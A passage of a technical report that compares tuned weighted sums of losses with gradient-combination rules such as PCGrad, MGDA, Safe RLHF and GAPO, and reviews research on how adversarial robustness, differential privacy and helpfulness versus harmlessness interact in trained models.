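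On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues trained every method with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and with the best of three weight penalty strengths for that method. They chose models on validation images and reported accuracy on separate test images, which several earlier papers had not done. The plain sum reached 90.90%, PCGrad 90.93%, MGDA 90.22% and the better version of random weights 90.99%. Each method had only three runs, but the 95% confidence intervals extended only about 0.1 points either way, so any advantage for PCGrad was tiny. One pass through the data took 287 seconds with the sum and about 10,150 seconds with PCGrad.

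The sum also performed about as well as these rules on Meta-World after Kurin and colleagues stabilised training with three standard techniques, namely a larger store of past experience, a different normalisation of rewards and a penalty on large weights. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. One run took about 15 hours with the sum and nine days with PCGrad.

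In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights. They trained translation models from English into French and one other language, keeping the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. For each language pair, they tried nine weightings of the sum at each of six learning rates, for 54 models. They ran MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm, IMTL and random weighting with the same learning rates, batch size and number of steps, and also tried six values of GradNorm's exponent.

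For French with Chinese and French with German, every rule reached the same front as the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights that the rules implicitly gave each language barely changed, so the rules amounted to a fixed weighting. Which rule did best depended on how much each language counted in the evaluation, but whatever the languages' relative importance, some weighted sum did at least as well.

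The weighted sum had nine times as many training runs as PCGrad in this comparison. The finding that a single weighted sum could match each rule still holds, but a developer who can do only one run doesn't know in advance which weights to use.

On CelebA, Xin and colleagues measured test errors of 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. The figures they collected from earlier papers ranged from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad and from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA. Because results for the same method differ by one or two points, a claimed gain of a quarter of a point is hard to believe. Many of the lower published figures were close to Xin and colleagues' own validation errors, which were about 0.3 to 0.5 points below their test errors.

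The two groups disagreed about equal weights. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times as large as the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found that the plain sum still worked. In the experiments of Xin and colleagues, most of the best trade-offs gave the labelling loss a weight below 0.2. The evidence for a *tuned* weighted sum is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding the losses with equal weights.

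### Do the rules work by reducing overfitting?

Kurin and colleagues suggested that the rules act as regularisers, which keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. They repeated the CelebA experiment without dropout or weight penalties. The plain sum and most of the rules drove the training loss of every task close to its minimum, so conflict did little to stop the network from learning. The sum began to overfit earlier than the rules, which delayed overfitting much as a weight penalty does, but stopping the sum early gave about the same peak accuracy.

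Several mechanisms could plausibly explain this. MGDA can stop at weights where the total loss could still fall, which resembles early stopping. Towards the end of training, the gradient of the total loss was indeed larger under MGDA than under the sum. With three or more tasks, PCGrad's random order of projections amounts to randomly reweighting the losses, and such noise often reduces overfitting. In a more direct test, a version of GradDrop that masked gradient entries regardless of their signs performed about as well as the original on CelebA, so resolving sign conflicts was apparently not what made GradDrop work.

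The translation results fit the regularisation explanation less well. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French, so it should have benefited most from regularisation. On new text, weighted sums with weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results for both languages at once. The rules settled near equal weights and did significantly worse. Kurin and colleagues offered regularisation only as a partial explanation.

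### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

A model that minimises a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto-optimal. If the losses are convex, each point on the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so a weighted sum can miss part of the front however carefully a developer tunes the weights.

Three models are enough to show this. Suppose that model A has a loss of 1 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness, model B has 5 and 1, and model C has 3.5 on both. None of them dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With weight w on harmlessness and 1 − w on helpfulness, the totals are

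A: 5 − 4w  B: 1 + 4w  C: 3.5.

A beats C whenever w is above 0.375, and B beats C whenever w is below 0.625. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so no weighting selects C, although it is the only balanced model of the three. C lies above the straight line from A to B, where the front is not convex. If its losses were both 2.5, a weighting near one half would select it. Minimising the larger of the two losses, instead of their weighted sum, selects C in either case.

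Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when such gaps arise in a linear network with one shared layer of q units and a separate output layer for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time, so the front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. The same is true of non-linear networks wide enough to fit every task.

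With fewer units than tasks, the tasks compete for capacity. For q = 1, a weighted sum can reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' individually optimal predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the front, this condition is also necessary. For two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough, so a weighted sum can miss part of the front only when there are at least three tasks. For k tasks with randomly drawn predictions, the chance that the condition holds shrinks roughly as 2 to the power of −k². A similar condition applies at q = k − 1, but Hu and colleagues did not solve the cases in between.

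Hu and colleagues checked the result by training a network with a single shared unit to predict three of the torques in a robot arm. Across 100,000 random weightings, the weighted sums clustered at solutions that favoured one or two of the tasks. MGDA found a balanced solution in the middle of the Pareto front that no weighted sum had reached. This is a real advantage, but the network was far narrower than any that people would deploy. Hu and colleagues did not dispute the 2022 experiments, but argued that the convex theory cannot explain why weighted sums did so well in them.

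Their result does not carry over directly to language models, where harmlessness and helpfulness usually share the same outputs and may require opposite answers. Extra width cannot remove that trade-off, but it may still remove the non-convex part of the front, which a weighted sum cannot reach. The DPO loss on a preference pair is a convex function of the margin m, so if a model could set m freely on every pair, a weighted sum could reach every part of the front for the training losses, even when the two objectives label a pair in opposite ways. A weighted sum can therefore miss trade-offs only where the model's limited flexibility restricts which combinations of margins it can produce.

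Hu and colleagues also pointed out that randomising between models fills in a dent. In the example above, using A for half of all requests and B for the rest gives average losses of 3 and 3, both lower than C's. But a developer who wants every answer to be reasonably safe, not just safe on average, might still prefer C.

A dent that exists in theory may not matter much in a given application. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares a weighted sum with a search method that can reach dents, using both to reduce bias in a classifier. The two fronts looked similar, although the weighted sum needed more trial weightings to cover its front. The comparison used new data, so the search method's guarantee, which applies only to training data, did not cover it.

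### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2022 experiments did not settle whether newer rules beat a tuned weighted sum. Neither group tested CAGrad or Nash-MTL, and many other rules have appeared since. For example, *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) compares a rule called ConicGrad with 12 other methods and presents it as state of the art. But the paper's linear baseline is the plain average of the losses, with no tuned weights.

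*Rep-MTL* (2025) compares several methods on a task of classifying images from three sources. Equal weights reached 92.55% accuracy, PCGrad 92.48%, Nash-MTL 93.32% and separately trained models 93.03%. The paper's own method, which works on the network's shared internal representation, reached 94.38%. PCGrad again added nothing to equal weights, but some newer methods did better. It is unclear how much of that gain a tuned sum could have matched. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) describes an edge-detection task that was learned poorly because of the size of its gradient, although the gradient's direction was very similar to another task's. Weights from a grid search prevented the harm.

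Uneven tuning has also persisted. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares its new rule with seven other optimisers, all at their default settings. One of them collapsed to a clinical score of 0.076. The paper attributes this to the method's design, but the default settings could also be the cause.

*Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) states that methods which set weights from the losses alone often underperform methods that use the gradients. This claim concerns automatic weighting, not a fixed weighting found by search. Even random weights are not easy to beat, and *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) treats them as a key baseline.

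The evidence is mixed at larger scale. Hoang and colleagues found gains in multilingual fine-tuning, but they compared against language-balanced batches, which are close to equal weighting. Lu and Jiang tried nine algorithms on language models of up to eight billion parameters, and neither the weighted sum nor the more elaborate methods reliably prevented interference.

The rules do not reliably beat a well-tuned weighted sum. The stronger argument for them is that they might remove the need to search for weights. *AutoScale* (2025) similarly reports that weighted sums did as well or better in many large experiments, but that finding good weights efficiently remains a major open problem. It proposes finding them within a single training run.

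### Controls for a safety study

Anyone who claims that a rule resolves a conflict between safety objectives should compare it with a weighted sum whose weights and learning rate have both been properly tuned, giving each method a similar number of trial runs. Plotting the objectives against each other also helps, because a gain in helpfulness can offset a large loss of harmlessness in an average score, and the ranking of methods can change with the weights in that average.

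The methods should also get equal compute, measured in time or arithmetic operations rather than training steps. In the translation experiments, computing separate gradients for MGDA cut the speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A model four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and did better on both languages. The overhead may be smaller in RLHF, where generating the answers takes much of the time.

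Several random seeds are necessary to tell a gain from luck, but they don't make up for a coarse search. Xin and colleagues simulated studies that each tried three learning rates a factor of ten apart, with a different starting value in each study. The best result varied six to seven times as much between these studies as it did between seeds at a fixed learning rate.

Finally, a study needs a model trained on each objective alone, with the same data and stopping rule. If harmlessness also declines late in a run that trains only for harmlessness, the cause is probably overfitting or instability, and no rule for combining gradients will fix it. Single-objective models also show how much there is to gain. On the 50 robot tasks, CAGrad had a success rate of 52% and PCGrad 50%, while separately trained agents reached 74%.

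## Adversarial robustness and differential privacy in image classifiers

Image classifiers are a well-studied case of two safety goals in one model. One goal is robustness against attackers who alter an image, by amounts too small for people to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The other is privacy against attackers who study a trained classifier to learn whose images its developers used. Defences exist against both attacks, but each defence can weaken the other, and using both usually lowers accuracy. Opposed gradients explain only a small part of these effects.

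### How each defence changes training

The usual defence against altered images is adversarial training. It minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of max ℓ(θ, x + p, y), with the maximum over all |p|∞ ≤ γ.

Here θ denotes the weights, x is an image with label y, and p is a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most γ. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, γ is often 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Developers can rarely find the exact maximum, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and brings p back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. They then update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, so robustness has a loss and a gradient like any other objective.

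Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training data, unlike privacy awareness in language models, which concerns how a model handles personal information in its answers. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible models,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

At ε = 2, including one person's image can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The standard way to achieve this in deep learning is DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, shortens any that are longer than a threshold R, and adds random noise to the sum:

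Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, R) + σR · N(0, I), where clip(g, R) = min(1, R/|g|) g.

The developer sets the noise multiplier σ, and N(0, I) is a vector of independent standard normal values.

Bu and Zhang (2022) point out in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that DP-SGD modifies the optimisation and leaves the objective unchanged. DP-SGD therefore has no loss of its own, and so no privacy gradient that could have a negative dot product with the robustness gradient. Gradient conflict in the strict sense cannot occur between privacy and robustness, but DP-SGD does change the relative size of the existing gradients.

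### What clipping does to adversarial examples

Suppose a minibatch contains four clean images, each with gradient (0.5, 0), and one adversarial image with gradient (−2.4, 3.2). The model gets the adversarial image badly wrong, so its gradient is long, with length 4. Its cosine with the clean gradients is −0.6. Without clipping, the sum of the five gradients is (−0.4, 3.2). The dot product of this sum with the adversarial gradient is 11.2, and with each clean gradient it is −0.2, so a step improves the model greatly on the adversarial image and makes it slightly worse on the clean ones.

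Clipping at R = 1 leaves the clean gradients unchanged but shrinks the adversarial gradient to (−0.6, 0.8), so the sum becomes (1.4, 0.8). The sum's dot product is 0.7 with each clean gradient and −0.8 with the original adversarial gradient, so the step now makes the model worse on the adversarial image. Clipping moved the harm from the clean images to the adversarial one by changing only the length of the adversarial gradient, while the cosines between the gradients stayed the same.

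Standard adversarial training perturbs every image, so clean and adversarial images don't compete in quite this way. Clipping then shrinks gradients most for the images that the attack fools most badly.

The noise obscures all gradients alike. With a million weights, σ = 1 and R = 1, the noise vector is about 1,000 long. The clipped gradients of 1,000 images can add up to that length only if they all have length 1 and point the same way. The noise favours no direction and would average out over enough steps, but each step uses some of the privacy budget.

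### Robust training exposes the training data

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) measured how much robust training reveals about the training images, using membership inference, an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set. Members and non-members had equal weight in the tests, so random guessing would score 50%. The simplest attack guesses "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues added a version that uses the model's confidence on a perturbed copy of the image.

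Adversarial training with PGD made the attack more successful on all three image datasets. The figures below are for the more successful of the two attacks on each model. They are a worst case, because Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best.

| Dataset | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (portraits of 38 people) | 55.85% | 68.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST (grey images of clothing) | 57.12% | 64.49% |
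| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% |

Memorisation is the likely cause of the leak. The robust CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 96% of its training images under adversarial perturbation but only 47% of new ones, and an attacker can use this gap to infer which images were in the training set. This membership inference was 57% accurate when Song and colleagues perturbed none of the training images during training, 67% when they perturbed half and 76% when they perturbed all of them. Larger perturbations and larger networks also increased the leak. When Song and colleagues removed a few images and retrained, the robust model's confidence on those images changed more than the undefended model's.

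The paper tested six robust training methods, three of which give provable guarantees. On Fashion-MNIST, models trained with those three fitted even the training images poorly, and membership inference against them succeeded at most 53% of the time, less often than against the undefended model. Robust training therefore leaks membership when the network has enough capacity to memorise the perturbed images.

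Another experiment improved robustness and privacy together by adding a penalty that makes the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images more alike. On Yale Face, accuracy on new images under attack rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, while membership inference fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. Accuracy on clean images dropped by two points, and membership inference still worked better than against the undefended model. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict is fundamental, but they saw no direct tension between the two goals, and their results support this view. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) also reports a trade-off between privacy and robustness, for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100.

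### Whether private training makes a model easier to fool

Other researchers studied the reverse effect, that of differential privacy on robustness. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) showed that DP-SGD noticeably changes a classifier's decision boundaries. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) concluded that private models may be more vulnerable to attack. With gradient masking, a model can appear robust merely because its gradients no longer guide the attacker well.

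Bu and Zhang attributed such findings largely to poor tuning. The clipping threshold and learning rate do not affect the privacy guarantee, but they can greatly affect robustness. In one experiment, they trained only the last layer of a network pre-trained on public images, using CIFAR-10 with ε = 2 and no adversarial training. At a learning rate of 1/2, the model classified 92.7% of clean images correctly but only 27.0% under an attack of size 2/255. At a learning rate of 1/64, the figures were 89.5% and 81.0%. The most robust non-private model in the same comparison reached 94.3% and 79.6%. A developer who tuned only for clean accuracy would have chosen the higher of these two learning rates and blamed privacy for the low robustness.

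Clipping may even improve robustness. Bu and Zhang analysed a linear classifier for two classes, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. In ordinary training, the harder class has larger gradients and pulls the boundary towards the position with the fewest errors on clean data. Strong clipping gives every example an equal pull, and the boundary can settle where it resists attack better. Clipping had the opposite effect in the numerical example above, so whether it helps or hurts robustness depends on which examples have the large gradients.

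This result comes from training a single layer on fixed features, which is much easier than training a whole network. When Bu and Zhang trained all layers of a residual network to recognise smiles in the CelebA photographs, both the private and the non-private versions got only about 1% of images right at 2/255, although Bu and Zhang had not carefully tuned the settings for robustness. All the attacks in these comparisons also rely on gradients, so gradient masking may explain some of the apparent robustness.

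Recent work still mostly suggests that differential privacy reduces adversarial robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) states that models trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust because clipping and noise slow convergence and make the boundaries between classes less smooth. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound on the loss under attack, which suggests that the noise makes such networks more vulnerable. Both explanations concern lost signal, and neither requires a gradient that opposes robustness.

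### Training for both goals at once

Joint training complicates privacy accounting. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019), an early attempt to combine the two goals, noted that an adversarial example carries information about the private image it came from. If training uses several versions of one image, all of them must count as one person's contribution. In their survey *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), Duddu, Zhang and Asokan describe one solution, which is to average the gradients of all versions of an image before clipping. The extra versions greatly increase training time and memory use.

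In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) trained the same small network in four ways on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy on clean test images was 99.03% with ordinary training, 99.20% with adversarial training, 96.10% with differentially private training (DP-SGD at ε = 3.8) and 94.43% with both. Private training lowered accuracy by 2.9 points without adversarial training and by 4.8 points with it. Adversarial training also improved robustness slightly less when training was private, and this difference was larger on CIFAR-10.

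Hayes and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to curvature. For a simple linear classifier, the greatest curvature of the adversarial loss at the best solution is

γ / (2|θ*|),

where θ* is the optimal weight vector. A stronger attack raises the numerator, and tighter clipping lowers the denominator because it keeps the weights small. Both make the loss surface sharper, so a step of a given size is more likely to overshoot, even if no gradients conflict. In 5,000 linear classifiers that Hayes and colleagues trained on MNIST, sharper solutions tended to have lower test accuracy. Half of these models used clipping without noise and the other half full DP-SGD, and the pattern was nearly the same.

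Bu and Zhang also measured the loss in robustness in their experiments with a pre-trained network. They tuned all four models below for robustness. The models that had adversarial training were trained on perturbations of up to 2/255, and the attack in the last column is twice as strong.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.29% | 53.56% |
| Adversarial | 93.42% | 83.07% |
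| Private, ε = 2 | 89.69% | 68.85% |
| Private and adversarial, ε = 2 | 90.46% | 75.56% |

Among the adversarially trained models, differential privacy lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and accuracy under attack by 7.5 points. Adversarial training raised the private model's accuracy under attack by 6.7 points, compared with 29.5 points for the non-private model. Relaxing the privacy budget to ε = 8 recovered about 3 of the 7.5 points lost under attack.

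Combinations that need less computation may be enough for some purposes. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) aims at certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction. DP-SGD alone gave unsatisfactory results, but adding a few noisy copies of each image during training gave strong certified robustness with no additional loss of privacy. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) found that combining DP-SGD with adversarial training resisted privacy attacks about as well as DP-SGD alone, but the combination's formal guarantee still needs rigorous analysis. *DeMem* (2024) tries to reduce the privacy leakage caused by adversarial training by targeting memorisation directly.

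*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the mathematics of differential privacy to the pixels of an image, so that changing a few of them cannot alter the prediction. The title causes some confusion because the method does not protect the training data.

### Clean accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy and robustness both have gradients, and *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) measured the conflict between them in a linear classifier that tells handwritten ones from twos. As the permitted perturbation grew from 0.05 to 0.3, the conflict increased and accuracy fell on both clean and perturbed images. But a larger perturbation also makes the task harder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict.

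Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They studied invariance regularisation, which penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of a clean image and its perturbed copy. They measured the cosine between the gradient of this penalty and the gradient of the classification loss on both images combined.

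For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the gradients averaged 0.06, and the gradients had opposite signs for more than 40% of the parameters. Waseda and colleagues call this gradient conflict, but unrelated gradients would give similar figures. The share of parameters with opposite signs stayed high with larger batches, so minibatch noise probably does not explain it.

Waseda and colleagues split the penalty into two terms. The first pulls the perturbed representation towards the clean one, which removes the attacker's influence. The second pulls the clean representation towards the perturbed one, which corrupts it, and training on this term alone produced strong conflict with classification. They therefore dropped the second term with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation z as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient. This raised the cosine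 similarity between the penalty and classification gradients to 0.68.

However, accuracy did not improve. The remaining problem was batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so a shared layer fits neither well. Waseda and colleagues gave each kind its own normalisation layers during training. Robust accuracy in the table is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

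| Change to training | Cosine | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |

Separate normalisation improved both clean and robust accuracy in all four combinations of dataset and network, although the cosine between the gradients stayed near zero. The stop-gradient alone improved both in only two of the four. Waseda and colleagues explain that it also weakens the penalty, which lets the clean and perturbed representations drift further apart and worsens the normalisation problem. With separate normalisation in place, the stop-gradient improved clean accuracy in all four cases and robustness in three. Opposed gradients were therefore a real but secondary problem, and a higher cosine was a poor guide to whether accuracy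 had improved.

The full method, which includes several other changes, reached 87.8% clean and 49.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.8% and 42.4% for standard adversarial training, so at least part of the apparent trade-off came from the training set-up. The normalisation fix may not transfer to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they normalise differently.

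### Which defences can be combined

Research on larger sets of defences uses "conflict" more broadly, to mean that adding one defence makes another ineffective. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to test DP-SGD and adversarial training alongside three methods for proving ownership. Watermarking trains the model to memorise assigned labels for 100 unrelated images. Radioactive data hides small perturbations in a tenth of the training images, so the owner can recognise any model trained on them. Dataset inference adds nothing to training and checks whether a suspect model behaves as if it had learned from the owner's data.

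DP-SGD reduced accuracy on the watermark from 97–99% to 36% on MNIST, 30% on Fashion-MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 model was hardly usable anyway, with a clean accuracy of 38%. The other two methods still worked. Memorising a watermark requires large gradients from a few unusual images, and DP-SGD is designed to limit such gradients. When Szyller and Asokan exempted the watermark images from clipping and noise, accuracy on them recovered to 97%, 99% and 67%. This is good evidence that the watermark failed because DP-SGD suppressed its training signal, but it is unclear whether the exempted model still satisfies the formal privacy guarantee.

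Adversarial training left the watermark intact, but accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 65%. Exempting the watermark images from adversarial training raised it only to 69%. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the watermark's arbitrary labels make it easier to find a perturbation that fools the model. The two tasks may compete for the same weights, but comparisons of finished models cannot show whether their gradients were opposed. With radioactive data, the model remained robust, but the ownership signal fell from 0.202 to 0.003 because adversarial training replaces the marked images with newly perturbed ones. Weakening either defence's settings did not produce a good compromise for any conflicting pair.

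*SoK* (2023), short for "systematisation of knowledge", extends this work to how a defence affects risks it does not target. According to *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such effects, *SoK*'s framework identified overfitting and memorisation as key drivers. Model size and dataset size also matter, but *Amulet* notes that there is still no comprehensive evaluation.

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computation, so Duddu and colleagues proposed a rule, Def\Con, to predict whether two unmodified defences will work together. If both apply at the same stage (before, during or after training), the rule predicts a conflict when the later defence changes the whole model or dataset, because that could override the earlier one. If they apply at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the first defence relies on a weakness that the second removes. A watermark,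 for example, relies on the model's ability to memorise odd examples.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule that allows any two defences to be combined if they are applied at different stages. They used balanced accuracy, which weights working and failing combinations equally, so guessing scores 50%. On eight combinations from earlier papers, Def\Con scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On 30 new combinations, they scored 86% and 36%. The second test is better because the earlier literature had also guided Def\Con's design. The experiments covered only two image datasets, and Def\Con ignores any loss of ordinary accuracy.

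Def\Con predicts a conflict between DP-SGD and adversarial training, since both change the whole model during training. This prediction applies when the two defences are used one after the other without modification. Bu and Zhang instead trained a model for both goals in the same steps, and three quarters of its predictions were correct under attack.

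## Helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

Researchers have studied helpfulness and harmlessness more than any other pair of objectives in language models. Helpfulness is not a safety goal, but this report includes it because a model trained only to be harmless could succeed by refusing every request. Developers also train nearly every assistant to be helpful, so any safety objective they add shares its weights with an objective that strongly favors doing what the user asks.

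### Training for one goal alone

Li and colleagues, who developed GAPO, measured how much optimizing for helpfulness or harmlessness affects the other. They started with an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 answer pairs labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model scored helpfulness, and a separate cost model scored harm. They used the negative of the harm score as the harmlessness score.

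The starting model averaged 2.33 on helpfulness and 1.78 on harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone changed these scores to 9.52 and −11.77, and the share of harmless answers fell from 69% to 39%. Training for harmlessness alone gave scores of −7.21 and 13.05. Almost every answer from that model was harmless, largely because it refused most prompts.

The single-objective runs show what happens to a goal when a model isn't trained on it, but they don't show that improving one goal must always worsen the other. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, every method that Li and colleagues used to train on both goals raised both average scores above the starting model's, although none matched the single-objective runs on the goals those runs were trained for.

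### Conflict in the labels

Part of the conflict exists in the labels before training computes any gradient. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The helpfulness label favours a complete, well-organised answer, while the harmlessness label favours a refusal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted such pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to safety-related questions. (The first author is Moxin Li, not the Li of the GAPO paper.) The two labels disagreed on 53.83% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if they were independent. This fits a finding in the dataset's own paper, *BeaverTails* (2023), that the helpfulness reward does not correlate significantly with the safety label. In HelpSteer, a dataset about general answer quality, at least two of five objectives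 disagreed on only 17.94% of pairs, compared with about 94% expected for independent labels.

On a DPO pair with opposed labels, one loss falls as the margin m rises and the other loss grows. Every value of m is therefore Pareto-optimal for that pair. A weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w is lowest at

m = log(w / (1 − w)),

which is 0 at equal weights, so the model keeps the reference model's relative preference between the two answers. At w = 0.8 it is 1.39. A rule for combining gradients can pick a different compromise, but it cannot satisfy both labels.

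The conflict between two objectives in the weights depends on how the gradients of individual pairs combine. At the start of DPO, the two objectives' gradients on any one pair are identical or exactly opposite, depending on whether their labels agree. If the gradients of different pairs were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the objectives' gradients over a dataset would be the share of pairs on which the labels agree minus the share on which they disagree. This gives −0.08 for BeaverTails and −0.2 for the Reddit summaries described earlier. However, the gradients of real pairs are not at right angles. If most of the opposed pairs contrast compliance with refusal, their gradients probably share a direction and reinforce each other, and the conflict in the weights could be much stronger than these values indicate.

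Gradients can also conflict even when the helpfulness and harmlessness labels never disagree. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it more likely to refuse innocent ones that resemble them. The harmlessness gradient on the dangerous prompts then opposes the helpfulness gradient on the innocent ones.

To test the effect of label conflict, Moxin Li and colleagues trained models on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had opposed labels. The Pareto front dropped as that share rose, for both training methods they tried. At 90%, DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and then averages their weights, did little better than no preference training. Because the objectives are trained separately, gradient conflict at a training step cannot explain this result. More likely, models trained on mostly opposite labels move away from their common starting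 point in roughly opposite directions, and averaging cancels the movement.

The conflict can also arise in the reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The combined models often did worse than the single-purpose ones. Neurons associated with one goal promoted it and often suppressed the other. These findings concern activations rather than gradients, but they are a good reason to use a separate reward model for each goal.

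### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues' method, Safe RLHF, does this. Annotators mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the two answers to a prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety marks, so its output is meant to be above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. With a meaningful zero point, harmlessness can become a limit instead of a second thing to maximise:

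maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0,

where J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost plus a margin that the developer sets. Training handles the limit with a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_R + λ J_C.

The algorithm alternates between updating the weights θ and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also process images, gives the multiplier's update as

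ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

with α as a learning rate. The price rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harmlessness a weight of λ/(1 + λ). Safe RLHF is therefore a weighted sum whose weights change in response to measured harm. It never computes the angle between the gradients.

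If λ settles at a positive value, the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients must point in exactly opposite directions at that point, apart from the effect of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A working constraint should therefore produce strong gradient conflict at the end of such a run.

Human evaluators found that three rounds of Safe RLHF made Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant model, more helpful and less harmful. But in Li and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF raised harmlessness only from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier λ fell quickly. Their settings make this plausible, since λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was zero. If the average cost had stayed at −1.78, λ would have halved after about 56 updates and fallen to 0.1 after about 500, leaving harmlessness with 9% of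 the total weight.

In that case the method did what the developers asked, and a stricter limit would have kept pushing the model toward safer answers. Constraining the average is a more serious weakness, because very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. Only 68% of the final model's answers were harmless, even though the average met the limit. Dai and colleagues first constrained every possible answer, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on each one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods with tighter constraints. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of its mean.

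### GAPO

GAPO addresses MGDA's bias towards short gradients. It first divides each gradient by a power p of its own length,

gᵢ / |gᵢ|^p,

and then applies MGDA to the results. When both coefficients are positive, each objective's gain is proportional to |gᵢ|^p. With p = 0 this is ordinary MGDA and the gains are equal. With p = 1, an objective whose gradient is three times as long gains three times as much, and with p = 2 it gains nine times as much. Li and colleagues reason that a longer gradient belongs to an objective with more left to learn. It may also belong to one whose reward simply has a larger scale.

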